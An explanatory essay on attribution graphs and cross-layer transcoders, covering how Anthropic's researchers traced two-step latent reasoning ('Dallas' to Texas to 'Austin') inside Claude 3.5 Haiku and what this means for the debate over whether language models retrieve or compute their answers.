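# Attribution-graph evidence that deployed language models reason in hidden steps and plan ahead

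## The dispute over retrieval and what would count as evidence

An attribution graph is a diagram of the internal steps a language model takes to reach a particular output. Researchers at Anthropic introduced these graphs in March 2025. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had already released to the public. They reported that the model reached some answers using intermediate facts it never wrote down, and that it often represented a rhyme word internally before it began the line ending in that word.

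Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that language models learn their own strategies during training rather than having them programmed by hand, and that these strategies are encoded in billions of computations that developers cannot simply read. People who agree about what a model can do may therefore still disagree about how it does it, including whether it works answers out or retrieves them.

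### The retrieval view

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls today's language models n-gram models "on steroids". An n-gram model is an old, simple text predictor that counts how often each word follows a given run of n−1 words. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), it continues "The best pet is a" by checking whether "dog" or "cat" came next more often. Kambhampati puts GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at roughly n = 3,001. Such a model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, combining pieces of its training text, and cannot look up a passage exactly as a database would. He calls this approximate retrieval, and he thinks it explains why the models produce text that looks new and why they make false statements.

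François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, holds a looser version of this view. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he described language models as a "big interpolative memory". A forum post relaying his argument, *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, reports him as saying that models also memorize and retrieve program templates for familiar tasks, so retrieval in his sense covers much more than stored text.

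Kambhampati's main evidence came from planning puzzles. GPT-4 produced correct plans for about 30% of problems in Blocks World, a standard test domain about stacking blocks. His group then renamed the objects and actions without changing the logic. Renaming doesn't hinder ordinary planning software, but GPT-4's score fell sharply, as one would expect if it had relied on familiar wording.

Later results are more mixed. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 329 of 600 ordinary Blocks World problems and none of the 600 renamed ones. But o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to write long intermediate text before answering, solved 587 of the ordinary problems and 317 of the renamed ones. They argue that this kind of training compiles reasoning into retrieval: a checker picks out the model's successful attempts, the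 model trains on them, and it can then produce similar ones by recall.

That may be true, but if a low score is taken as evidence of retrieval and a high score as evidence of better retrieval, it is hard to see what score could settle the dispute. For example, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Kambhampati accepts that an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, but approximate retrieval is still his working hypothesis. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the model reasons as a human would. To make progress, researchers have to look at what happens between the question and the answer.

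### One prompt through the network

Take the prompt that Lindsey and colleagues used: "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The right continuation is "Austin".

The model first splits the text into about ten tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and includes information about the token's position. From then on, each position has its own running vector, which researchers call the residual stream.

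The rest of the network is a stack of layers. Each layer reads the running vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back in, so later layers can build on what earlier ones found. Two components do the work:

- Attention moves information between positions. At "is", attention can bring in information from "capital" or from "Dallas". It only looks backwards, so the vector at "capital" can take nothing from "Dallas", which comes later in the sentence.
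- The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector, filters out weak signals and shrinks the result to the original size.

Leaving out some rescaling, a layer does this to the vector x at each position:

x ← x + attention(x and the vectors before it)
x ← x + MLP(x)

MLPs seem to store much of a model's knowledge. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the vector points strongly in the direction that represents the bridge, the MLP's weights shift it toward the direction for San Francisco. They also cite experiments suggesting that this recall usually happens at the position of the subject, where later positions can retrieve the result. In the Dallas prompt, an MLP at "Dallas" could add "Texas", and attention could carry "Texas" forward to "is".

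After the last layer, the model uses the vector at "is" to choose the next token. It gives every token t in its vocabulary a score z(t), according to how well that token matches the vector, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(s)), with the sum running over all tokens s

If "Austin" gets most of the probability, the model will usually print "Austin". A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input to the choice of the next token. To produce a longer answer, the system adds the new token to the text and runs the whole network again.

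A model that replies "Austin" straight away has had one forward pass to find the answer. Any reasoning it did was latent, meaning that it took place in the activations (the numbers inside the network) and left no trace in the text. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) quotes a sceptical 2024 argument by Kambhampati and others that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. The premise is fair, since a forward pass runs through the same number of layers however hard the question is, and so cannot search for as long as a difficult problem might need. But two look-ups in a row don't require a long search, only one layer to find Texas and a later one to use it.

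### Two routes to "Austin"

The retrieval view implies a prediction about this prompt, although its defenders were writing about planning puzzles and did not make the prediction themselves. If the model is recalling a sentence from its training data, or blending several similar ones, then "Dallas" and "capital" together should directly make "Austin" more likely. Lindsey and colleagues call this a shortcut. The word "Dallas" may well activate information about Texas too, but the answer would not depend on it, so the model should still answer "Austin" if that information is changed.

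If the model computes the answer in two steps, it gets from Dallas to Texas and then uses Texas, together with "capital", to get to Austin. Replacing the intermediate representation of Texas with that of another state should then change the answer to that state's capital. The model's architecture allows it to use two-step computation, retrieval, or both at once, so evidence for one does not rule out the other.

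A two-step result would challenge the n-gram version of the retrieval view more than Chollet's. Each step is still recall of a fact, such as which state Dallas is in, but the n-gram version has trouble explaining how the model uses one recalled fact to look up another. Chollet could explain this more easily, because "find the state, then find its capital" might be one of the stored templates he describes.

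### Small networks and the objection to them

By 2023, researchers had already found networks that were clearly not relying on memorized answers. Beckmann and Queloz recount how Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network first memorized sums, then switched to a general procedure that turns numbers into angles and adds them. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had an internal representation of the board, which they could edit to change its predictions.

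The small-model objection is that these results are correct but don't carry over, because algorithms found inside small networks trained on narrow tasks reveal little about large deployed models. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) notes that toy models may differ from full-scale ones in architectural details, learning objective, training data and size. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute comes closest to making the objection itself in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. She writes that the evidence for abstract internal world models comes from transformers trained on narrow domains, and that the same claim about large language models still lacks strong support.

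These differences could determine whether an algorithm forms at all. A network trained only on modular sums has one rule to discover. Even then, in the experiments that Beckmann and Queloz describe, the general procedure appeared only when training penalized large weights, which favours compact solutions. A large model has much more to learn and much more room to memorize it. Mitchell worries that a big enough network can store a huge collection of narrow rules that together look like understanding until a sufficiently new situation arises.

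Othello-GPT may be such a collection. Mitchell describes follow-up work by student researchers who found a neuron that deals with the case where a player has just taken square A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. They conjectured that the network tracks the board by adding up many such rules. Beckmann and Queloz are much more sympathetic to the idea that models understand things, but they call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment and warn against extrapolating from a closed 64-square game to the open-ended world.

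The objection is only that the small networks leave open whether large models compute their answers or retrieve them. It provides no evidence of retrieval and doesn't rule out computation. The obvious reply is to find an algorithm at work in a deployed model.

### Reading a model and changing it

Suppose somebody wants to know whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step in reaching the answer Austin. The easy method is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. The experimenter gathers many prompts, some of which involve Texas, and records the activation vector x for each one at a chosen layer and position. Training then finds a weight vector w and a number b such that w·x + b is positive when the prompt involves Texas and negative when it doesn't. If the probe also classifies new prompts correctly, the activations contain information about Texas.

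Both routes to "Austin" allow for that. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, you might work out the word from the ripples, even though the pond doesn't use the word for anything.

A powerful probe can also compute the board state itself instead of reading it from the network. In the first Othello study, simple linear probes failed, while small neural networks trained as probes reached about 98% accuracy. Mitchell was unconvinced because a probe that strong might have reconstructed the board from a compressed record of the moves. She changed her mind when Nanda and colleagues relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, and linear probes reached 99.5%. That removed the worry about the probe, but researchers had to edit the board representation inside the network to find out whether the network used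 it.

Information that probes can read from a model's activations may have little effect on its output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) had models complete rhyming couplets. In the largest model of each of three families, probes could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. When the researchers replaced those activations with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme, only one of the three, Google's Gemma-3-27B, switched to the new rhyme at any substantial rate.

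Replacing activations in this way is an intervention, a deliberate change inside the network to see what it causes. A common form is activation patching. For the Dallas prompt, a researcher would first run the model on the same sentence with "Oakland", a city in California, in place of "Dallas" and save the activations. They would then run the Dallas prompt again, replacing the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones. If the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento", it depends on something in the activations that were replaced.

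Replacing the whole vector at "Dallas" in an early layer with the one for "Oakland" changes the city as well as the state. The model would then answer "Sacramento" even if it used the shortcut, because "Oakland" and "capital" would lead there directly. To distinguish the two routes, an experimenter has to change the state but not the city, which requires first finding the part of the activity that represents Texas. Attribution graphs, whose units come from auxiliary networks called transcoders, are one way to find it.

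Interventions can also mislead, because almost any model will change its answer if its activations are pushed far enough from their normal values. Millière and Buckner therefore ask for a change in behaviour that fits the hypothesis and that disturbance alone could not explain. An answer of "Sacramento" would meet this standard because it is the only city the two-step account predicts, but nonsense output would not. Lindsey and colleagues likewise treat effects on the model's output as their most important check, because outputs are simple to interpret and free of certain artifacts that affect measurements inside the network.

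### Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and it was still the company's "lightweight production model", meaning one deployed to ordinary users, when the tracing papers came out on 27 March 2025. Haiku was small by Anthropic's standards but general-purpose, so it is a far better test of the small-model objection than a network trained only on Othello moves. It is also closed, and Maar and colleagues complain that outsiders cannot reproduce the poetry findings, which rest on a small number of examples from this one model.

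Lindsey and colleagues call their cases existence proofs, meaning concrete evidence that specific mechanisms operate in certain contexts. They chose cases where the method had turned up something interesting, and they say the sample is biased. They suspect that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but do not guarantee it. One good case would refute the claim that language models never work through an intermediate step, but it would not show how often they do. Kambhampati's present view is about frequency. Quanta Magazine reports that he thinks that most of the time the models probably aren't learning the algorithm.

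## How an attribution graph is built and tested

The MLP neurons are the obvious place to look for the model's representation of Texas. An MLP expands the vector at a token position into a longer list of numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron. It would be convenient if one of those neurons represented Texas.

Most neurons, however, are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper that describes the method behind the Claude 3.5 Haiku results, gives the usual explanation that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Two neurons could represent three concepts if the first fired alone for one concept, the second fired alone for another, and both fired together for the third. This overlap causes little interference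 as long as the concepts rarely come up at the same time, but it makes either neuron hard to interpret on its own.

Neurons may be more useful than this suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, and found that about 200 neurons accounted for nearly all of the behaviour. They needed about as many features from an auxiliary network designed to be easier to interpret. But people may not be able to label the neurons, even when there are few of them. Ameisen and colleagues found that their own features scored higher than neurons on automated ratings of interpretability, even after they discarded weak neuron activations.

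### Transcoders

The method builds on *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024). A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from the same input. It has many more internal units, called features, than the MLP has neurons, but training penalizes it for using many of them at once. As a result, only a few features are active on any given token, and these often correspond to something a person can name.

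The sparse autoencoder, an earlier tool for finding sparse features, learns to reproduce the activations it receives. It is useful for listing what a model represents at one point in the network. It is less useful for tracing how one feature leads to another, because the path between them still runs through the MLP's neurons, each of which transforms its input nonlinearly. A transcoder replaces the MLP, so the path no longer passes through those neurons.

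Each transcoder feature has two vectors. The encoder vector determines how strongly the feature activates on a given input, and the decoder vector is what the feature adds to the MLP's output, scaled by its activation. If feature s feeds a later feature t at the same token position, its direct contribution is:

activation of s × (decoder vector of s · encoder vector of t)

The dot product in brackets is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. It is the same for every prompt, so researchers can learn something about a circuit from the weights alone.

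Dunefsky and colleagues picked features at random from a transcoder for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and tried to work out what each one did without reading any of the text that activated it. One feature drew on earlier features for semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. They guessed that it responded to semicolons inside academic citations, then looked at the text and found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This shows that the connections between features can carry information about what a feature does, although the example covers one feature in a small model.

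### The cross-layer version

In that earlier work, each transcoder wrote only to the output of the MLP it replaced. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each CLT feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

At a given token position, the CLT calculates its feature activations in layer ℓ as follows:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

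Here x(ℓ) is the residual stream vector in layer ℓ. E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature in that layer, and a(ℓ) is the resulting list of activations. JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The CLT then reconstructs the output of the MLP in layer ℓ by adding up what the features in that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) a(k), with the sum running over layers k = 1 to ℓ

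Each column of the decoder matrix D(k→ℓ) is the vector that one feature in layer k writes to the MLP output in layer ℓ, so a feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to.

Training minimizes the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss measures how far the CLT's outputs are from the MLPs' real outputs y(ℓ), over all L layers:

L_reconstruction = Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖², with the sum running over ℓ = 1 to L

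The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A CLT could make this loss small by using a huge number of features at once, which would defeat the purpose, so the second loss charges it for each active feature:

L_sparsity = λ Σ Σ tanh(c · ‖D(ℓ, i)‖ · a(ℓ, i)), with the sums running over all layers ℓ and over the N features i in each layer

In this formula, a(ℓ, i) is the activation of feature i in layer ℓ, and D(ℓ, i) is all of its decoder vectors joined end to end. Multiplying the two keeps training from lowering this loss just by making activations tiny and decoder vectors long. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so each clearly active feature adds about λ to the loss however strong it is, making the loss roughly proportional to the number of active features. The researchers choose λ, which sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy, and c, which sets how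 quickly tanh levels off.

The CLT lets features write to several layers because models often repeat a piece of information in layer after layer, strengthening it as they go. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues used a separate transcoder for each layer and found a path that passed through seven steps of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed these into features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. This makes the graph much easier to read but may hide steps that the original model takes.

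The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token. After training, researchers label the features by looking at the passages that activate them strongly and the output tokens they promote. The easiest to label are features near the input that respond to a particular word and features near the output that promote one. Ameisen and colleagues give these output features labels like "say Austin". Features in the middle layers tend to be more abstract and harder to label.

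### A replacement model for one prompt

Replacing all the MLPs with the CLT gives a replacement model. It can run on any text, but small errors in early layers grow as later layers build on them. Ameisen and colleagues found that, even with their best CLT for a small 18-layer research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time on a test set that excluded easy cases.

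The researchers therefore build a local replacement model for a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt, record what happens, and make two kinds of correction.

The first is to add back the errors. At every layer and token position, they calculate the difference between the MLP's real output and the CLT's reconstruction, y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ), and add it to the reconstruction as a fixed vector. The second is to freeze the parts of the model outside the MLPs that are not linear:

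- The attention patterns, which are the numbers that determine how much each position takes from each earlier position. Once these are fixed, attention only copies information from place to place and multiplies it by fixed matrices.
- The normalization denominators. Before each attention or MLP step, the model divides the residual stream vector by a measure of its size. The local replacement model always divides by the number recorded on this prompt.

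The local replacement model now gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but the corrections would force this match even if the CLT's features were useless. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to an approximation of a curve near one point, which matches the curve there but may diverge from it farther away. The original may also reach the same output by different internal steps, so they test mechanistic faithfulness separately.

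The freezing leaves each feature's threshold as the only nonlinear step, so everything between one feature and the next is multiplication and addition. But it also means the graph can show what information attention moved, not why the model attended to a particular position.

### Adding up the edges

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. There are nodes for the input tokens, for the active features at each position, for the errors, and for the likeliest output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t shows how much s directly adds to t's input in the local replacement model. When the source is a feature, the weight of the edge is:

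edge(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

The first term, a(s), is how active the source is on this prompt. The second is the strength of the connection, which Ameisen and colleagues get by adding up every linear path from the source to the target:

w(s→t) = Σ D(s→ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ→t) E(t), with the sum running over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads

D(s→ℓ) is the vector that s writes in layer ℓ, and E(t) is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J(ℓ→t) describes what happens to the written vector on its way to the target. Along some paths, the vector stays in the residual stream and arrives unchanged. Along others, an attention head (one of several units that work in parallel within an attention layer) carries it to a new position and multiplies it by the frozen attention weight and a fixed matrix belonging to that head. J adds up all these paths except those that pass through another feature, because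 those count as separate edges.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers. A Texas feature at "Dallas" writes the vector (2, 1) per unit of activation. When the model processes "is", one attention head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.5, and the head's matrix leaves the vector otherwise unchanged, so (1, 0.5) arrives at "is". If a "say Austin" feature there has the encoder vector (0.4, 0.2), the connection strength is 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the Texas feature has an activation of 4, the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2.

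Other sources feed "say Austin" as well:

| Source | Activation | Connection strength | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Capital feature | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Houston feature | 1 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| "Dallas" input token | | | 0.3 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.2 |
| Total input to "say Austin" | | | 3.1 |

If the threshold is 1.5, the "say Austin" feature is active at 3.1. Without the Texas feature, its input would be only 1.1, and it would be inactive. The edge from the "Dallas" token is part of a shortcut that reaches "say Austin" without going through Texas, but in this made-up example it is too weak to activate the feature alone.

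The edges add up exactly to the feature's input, apart from a constant if the encoder includes one. They don't always add up to its activation, which is zero whenever the input is below the feature's threshold. *DifFRACT* (2026), which applies the method to diffusion models, points out that breaking down the input also has the advantage of being informative when the feature is off.

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, a node's incoming edges account for all of its value only if the transcoders make no errors. Ameisen and colleagues remove that condition by adding error nodes. These have no incoming edges, so the graph shows how large their contributions are but not where they came from.

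Finding all these paths one by one would take far too long. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) describe the faster method in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. They run a single backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target's encoder vector, to get the edges from every earlier node to that target. Repeating this for each target fills in the graph. On the open-weight Qwen-3 models, the method took between a few seconds and a minute or two per prompt.

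### From millions of edges to a diagram

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers need to decide which ones matter. A feature's direct edge to the output is a poor guide, because a feature that acts only through other features may have no direct edge to "Austin" and still be essential.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore measure influence along every path. They replace each edge with its absolute value and divide the edges coming into each node by their total, so that they sum to 1. They put the results in a matrix A, with a row for each target and a column for each source. A contains the paths of one step. Multiplying it by itself gives A², which contains the paths of two steps, and so on. The total influence is:

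B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The shortcut on the right is the geometric series formula for matrices. It works because the graph has no loops, so the powers of A eventually become zero.

In a small example graph, a Texas feature has an incoming edge of 4 from the "Dallas" token and 1 from an error node, while the output "Austin" has an edge of 3 from Texas and 1 directly from "Dallas". Dividing each edge by the total entering its node gives 0.8 and 0.2 for the edges into Texas, and 0.75 and 0.25 for those into "Austin". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is 0.25 directly plus 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 through Texas, or 0.85 in total. Texas has an influence of 0.75, and the error node has 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15.

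To prune the graph, researchers rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until they account for about 80% of the total. If the model has several likely outputs, each counts in proportion to its probability. In the tiny graph, this step would keep "Dallas" and Texas and drop the error node. Researchers then score each remaining edge by multiplying its share of the target node's input by the target's influence, and keep the top edges until they account for 98% of the total. These settings typically leave about a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

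Dunefsky and colleagues pruned more greedily, working backwards from a target and keeping only the strongest contributors at each step, so they could drop a node early even if it mattered through many weak paths. Scoring every path together avoids this, but because the influence score uses absolute values, it treats a feature that suppresses "Austin" the same as one that promotes it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs are also arbitrary. For one prompt, keeping 95% of the influence left 236 nodes, keeping 80% left 55, and keeping 70% left 27.

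Fifty-five nodes are still a lot to take in, and many do nearly the same thing. Ameisen and colleagues show this with the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which their 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization. Only the word's initial D matters here, so the researchers combine the three features into one supernode. The simplified diagram shows "Digital" leading to "say D", which, together with the other initials, promotes "say DAG".

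CLT features are often narrower than the concepts people care about. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. Researchers address this by grouping features into supernodes, but they do it by hand and the choices are partly subjective. A Michael Jordan supernode, for example, included a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically but found no method that worked in every case. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the manual work.

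Lindsey and colleagues say that when the method works, an experienced person can often spot the key mechanisms within ten minutes and get the overall picture in one or two hours. This ease is a little worrying, because someone who expects to find a Texas step has a lot of freedom to group features together and label them Texas.

### Testing the graph in the original model

Lindsey and colleagues guard against this by changing the features in the original model. They fix their labels and supernodes before they measure the effects of any intervention, so they can't redraw the groups to suit the results.

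A researcher can change a feature in the original model even though the feature belongs to the CLT. They multiply the desired change in its activation by its decoder vector and add the result to the MLP's output. This allows three kinds of test:

- Inhibition turns a supernode down. If the graph is right, the supernodes that depend on it should weaken and the others should stay roughly the same.
- Injection turns on features that were inactive on the prompt, usually ones that the researcher has found on another prompt.
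- Swapping does both, for example by inhibiting Texas and injecting California.

In the acronym case, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the "Digital" features and, separately, the "Analytics" features. Both changes weakened the "say DA" supernode, as the graph predicted.

Setting a feature to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so researchers make larger changes. In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) got Gemma-2 (2B), a small open-weight model from Google, to switch its answer from Austin to Sacramento by multiplying its Texas features by −4 and setting its California features to ten times their original value. Ameisen and colleagues suspect such large changes are necessary because the features they select capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, but it means the size of the change needed is not a good measure of how much the model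 normally relies on a feature.

CLT features raise a further problem because each one writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes to layers 2 and 3. In the original model, the activity in layer 2 may cause the activity in layer 3. If a researcher changes layer 2, lets the effect spread, and then also adds the feature's change to layer 3, they count the effect on layer 3 twice.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a procedure called constrained patching:

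1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, feature activations and attention patterns.
2. Choose new activations for the features under test, and choose an intervention layer.
3. For each MLP up to the intervention layer, calculate the recorded output plus the change due to those features alone.
4. Hold the MLPs at these values up to the intervention layer, then let the later MLPs respond freely. The attention patterns stay as recorded.

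This prevents double counting, but it also guarantees some of the results in advance. If the Texas feature's activation in the table is reversed from 4 to −4, its edge changes from 2 to −2, so the input to "say Austin" should fall from 3.1 to −0.9. If "say Austin" reads from the residual stream no later than the intervention layer, the experiment is bound to match this prediction, so the match provides no new information about the model. No MLP has been free to respond in between, and the calculation uses the same decoder vector, attention patterns and encoder vector as the graph did.

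Suppose instead that a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. Inhibiting A can weaken B without any response from the original model's own layers, an effect Ameisen and colleagues describe as coming "for free". Whether C and the word weaken too is a better test, because that depends on how those layers respond. Lindsey and colleagues list two ways these later effects could contradict the graph: mechanisms missing from the graph might overwhelm a direct effect, or an indirect chain in the replacement model might not exist in the original. A drop in "say Austin" after inhibiting Texas may therefore be very weak evidence, which is one reason they give most weight to the model's output.

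The choice of intervention layer also affects the size of the measured effect. If the range extends too far, it holds the MLPs fixed in the layers where knock-on effects would happen, and the effect on the output shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. This is a reasonable way to find out whether an effect exists, but the reported effects are larger than those at a typical layer.

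An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features in each layer after the change, so knock-on effects can appear inside the range. But those effects come from the replacement model, and errors build up as the CLT repeatedly encodes and decodes the activity, so Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph.

### Tools for other models

In May 2025, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, an open-source library for the method, announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). It takes a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, then calculates and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling and grouping, and runs interventions. People who don't write code can do much of this on the website Neuronpedia. Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the library's default, with constrained patching as an option, so two intervention results from it may come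 from different kinds of test.

The library doesn't train transcoders, the step that takes the most computation. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) offer open-source software for that step in *CLT-Forge*. They trained a CLT for Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, in 17 hours on eight H100 chips. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training one for a model with nine billion parameters takes about 3,800 chip-hours.

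Partly for this reason, many of the transcoders available for open-weight models are the simpler kind that write to only one layer. The package page for *circuit-tracer* lists only this kind for the Qwen-3 models and for Gemma-3, which goes up to 27 billion parameters. Graphs for those models are likely to have longer chains of near-duplicate features than Anthropic's graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and so to need more grouping by hand.

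## The capital of the state containing Dallas

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", assigning it a 98% probability. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer back through the model's features and grouped the important ones into six supernodes.

Three of these, "Dallas", "state" and "capital", correspond loosely to words in the prompt. The "capital" supernode includes four features that respond most strongly to the exact word "capital", along with more general ones, such as a feature that activates on words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian.

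Several features for Texas-related contexts are active even though the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. Each represents something different, and none is specifically about Dallas or Austin. This matters for the experiments below, because if a supposed Texas feature actually represented "Austin", we would expect changing it to change the answer.

The other two supernodes push the model towards particular outputs. The "say a capital" features promote the names of capitals. One promotes a range of US state capitals, and another tends to activate just before the name of a country's capital, such as Warsaw or Canberra. The "say Austin" features promote "Austin" itself. One of these activates on landmarks in central Texas. The researchers put it in this group because of the word it promotes, but it could reasonably have gone in the "Texas" group.

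The main edges between the supernodes are:

- Dallas activates Texas, with some help from state.
- Capital activates "say a capital".
- Texas and "say a capital" both promote the answer "Austin", partly by activating "say Austin" and partly through direct edges to the output.
- Dallas also activates "say Austin" directly, without going through Texas.

The first three make up the two-step route, and the last is a shortcut.

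### Turning each group down

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph in Haiku itself. They inhibited the supernodes one at a time, setting the features to −2 times their normal activation. In this table, feature percentages are relative to normal activation, and output percentages are probabilities.

| Inhibited | What weakened | What changed less | Likeliest outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | | Austin 98% |
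| Dallas | Texas and "say Austin", both to 0% | The rest, 88% or more | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Capital | "Say a capital" and "say Austin", both to 5% or less | The rest, 67% to 93% | Texas 66% |
| "Say a capital" | "Say Austin", to 18% | The rest, 91% or more | Texas 76% |
| Texas | "Say Austin", to 21% | The rest, about 100% | Texas 11%, "located" 8%, "not" 7%, Austin 6% |
| State | "Say Austin", to 41%; Texas, to 64%; "say a capital", to 76% | The rest, 95% or more | Austin 91% |

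The first three inhibitions fit the two-step account well. With the Dallas features inhibited, the model still names a state capital but no longer identifies the right state. Inhibiting either the "capital" or the "say a capital" features makes it mostly name the right state instead of that state's capital. Constrained patching may automatically produce some of the changes in the features, but it does not automatically produce the changes in the output.

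Inhibiting the "state" group barely changed the answer, although it weakened several other groups. Perhaps "Dallas" is enough to lead the model to Texas, even if the prompt doesn't mention a state. Arora and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. They identified 23 neurons that fell into the same six groups, and "state" was the only group they could steer without changing the top answer.

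The result of suppressing the Texas features fits the two-step account less well. "Say a capital" was still fully active, so the account predicts that Haiku should name another state's capital, as it did without Dallas. Instead, its top answer was "Texas", the concept the researchers had suppressed. Its probabilities were spread thinly over words like "located" and "not", and no other state's capital was among the six most likely outputs. Austin fell from 98% to 6%, so the Texas features clearly have a large effect on it, but suppressing them may also have disrupted the model in ways the simple graph leaves out. In Llama, suppressing the Texas neurons did lead to the capitals of other states.

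### Putting California in the place of Texas

Inhibition only removes part of a model's computation, and many different changes can stop a model from giving the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore tried to make Haiku give a specific wrong answer.

The researchers built a second graph for the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". It had the same structure. The Oakland features activated California features, which combined with "say a capital" features to promote "Sacramento". The researchers then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and turned on the California features from the Oakland prompt. Haiku answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%.

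They repeated this with places from four other prompts. In every case they set the Texas features to −2 times their normal activation. The injection strengths below are multiples of the new features' activation on their original prompt.

| City in the other prompt | Features injected | Strength | Answer to the Dallas prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento, 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta, 78% |
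| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria, 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing, 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople, 93% |

These swaps are the strongest evidence in the Dallas case. A model that had only memorized the sentence would have no intermediate step to replace, and because the Dallas features were still active at their normal strength, it should have kept answering "Austin". Instead, the model named the capital of the injected place every time.

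The Byzantine example is the hardest to explain by memory of similar sentences, because Haiku's training data very probably contained no text giving Constantinople as the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model must have some way of getting from a place to its capital that works for whatever place it is given. That method could still be one of Chollet's stored templates, but the example is very hard to reconcile with the idea that the model is only continuing a familiar sequence of words.

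The three swaps to places outside the United States needed four times the injection strength of the two US ones. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a province, a country or an empire fits less naturally into a circuit handling a question about a state. Their explanation seems to me to fit the pattern, but five examples are too few to establish the cause.

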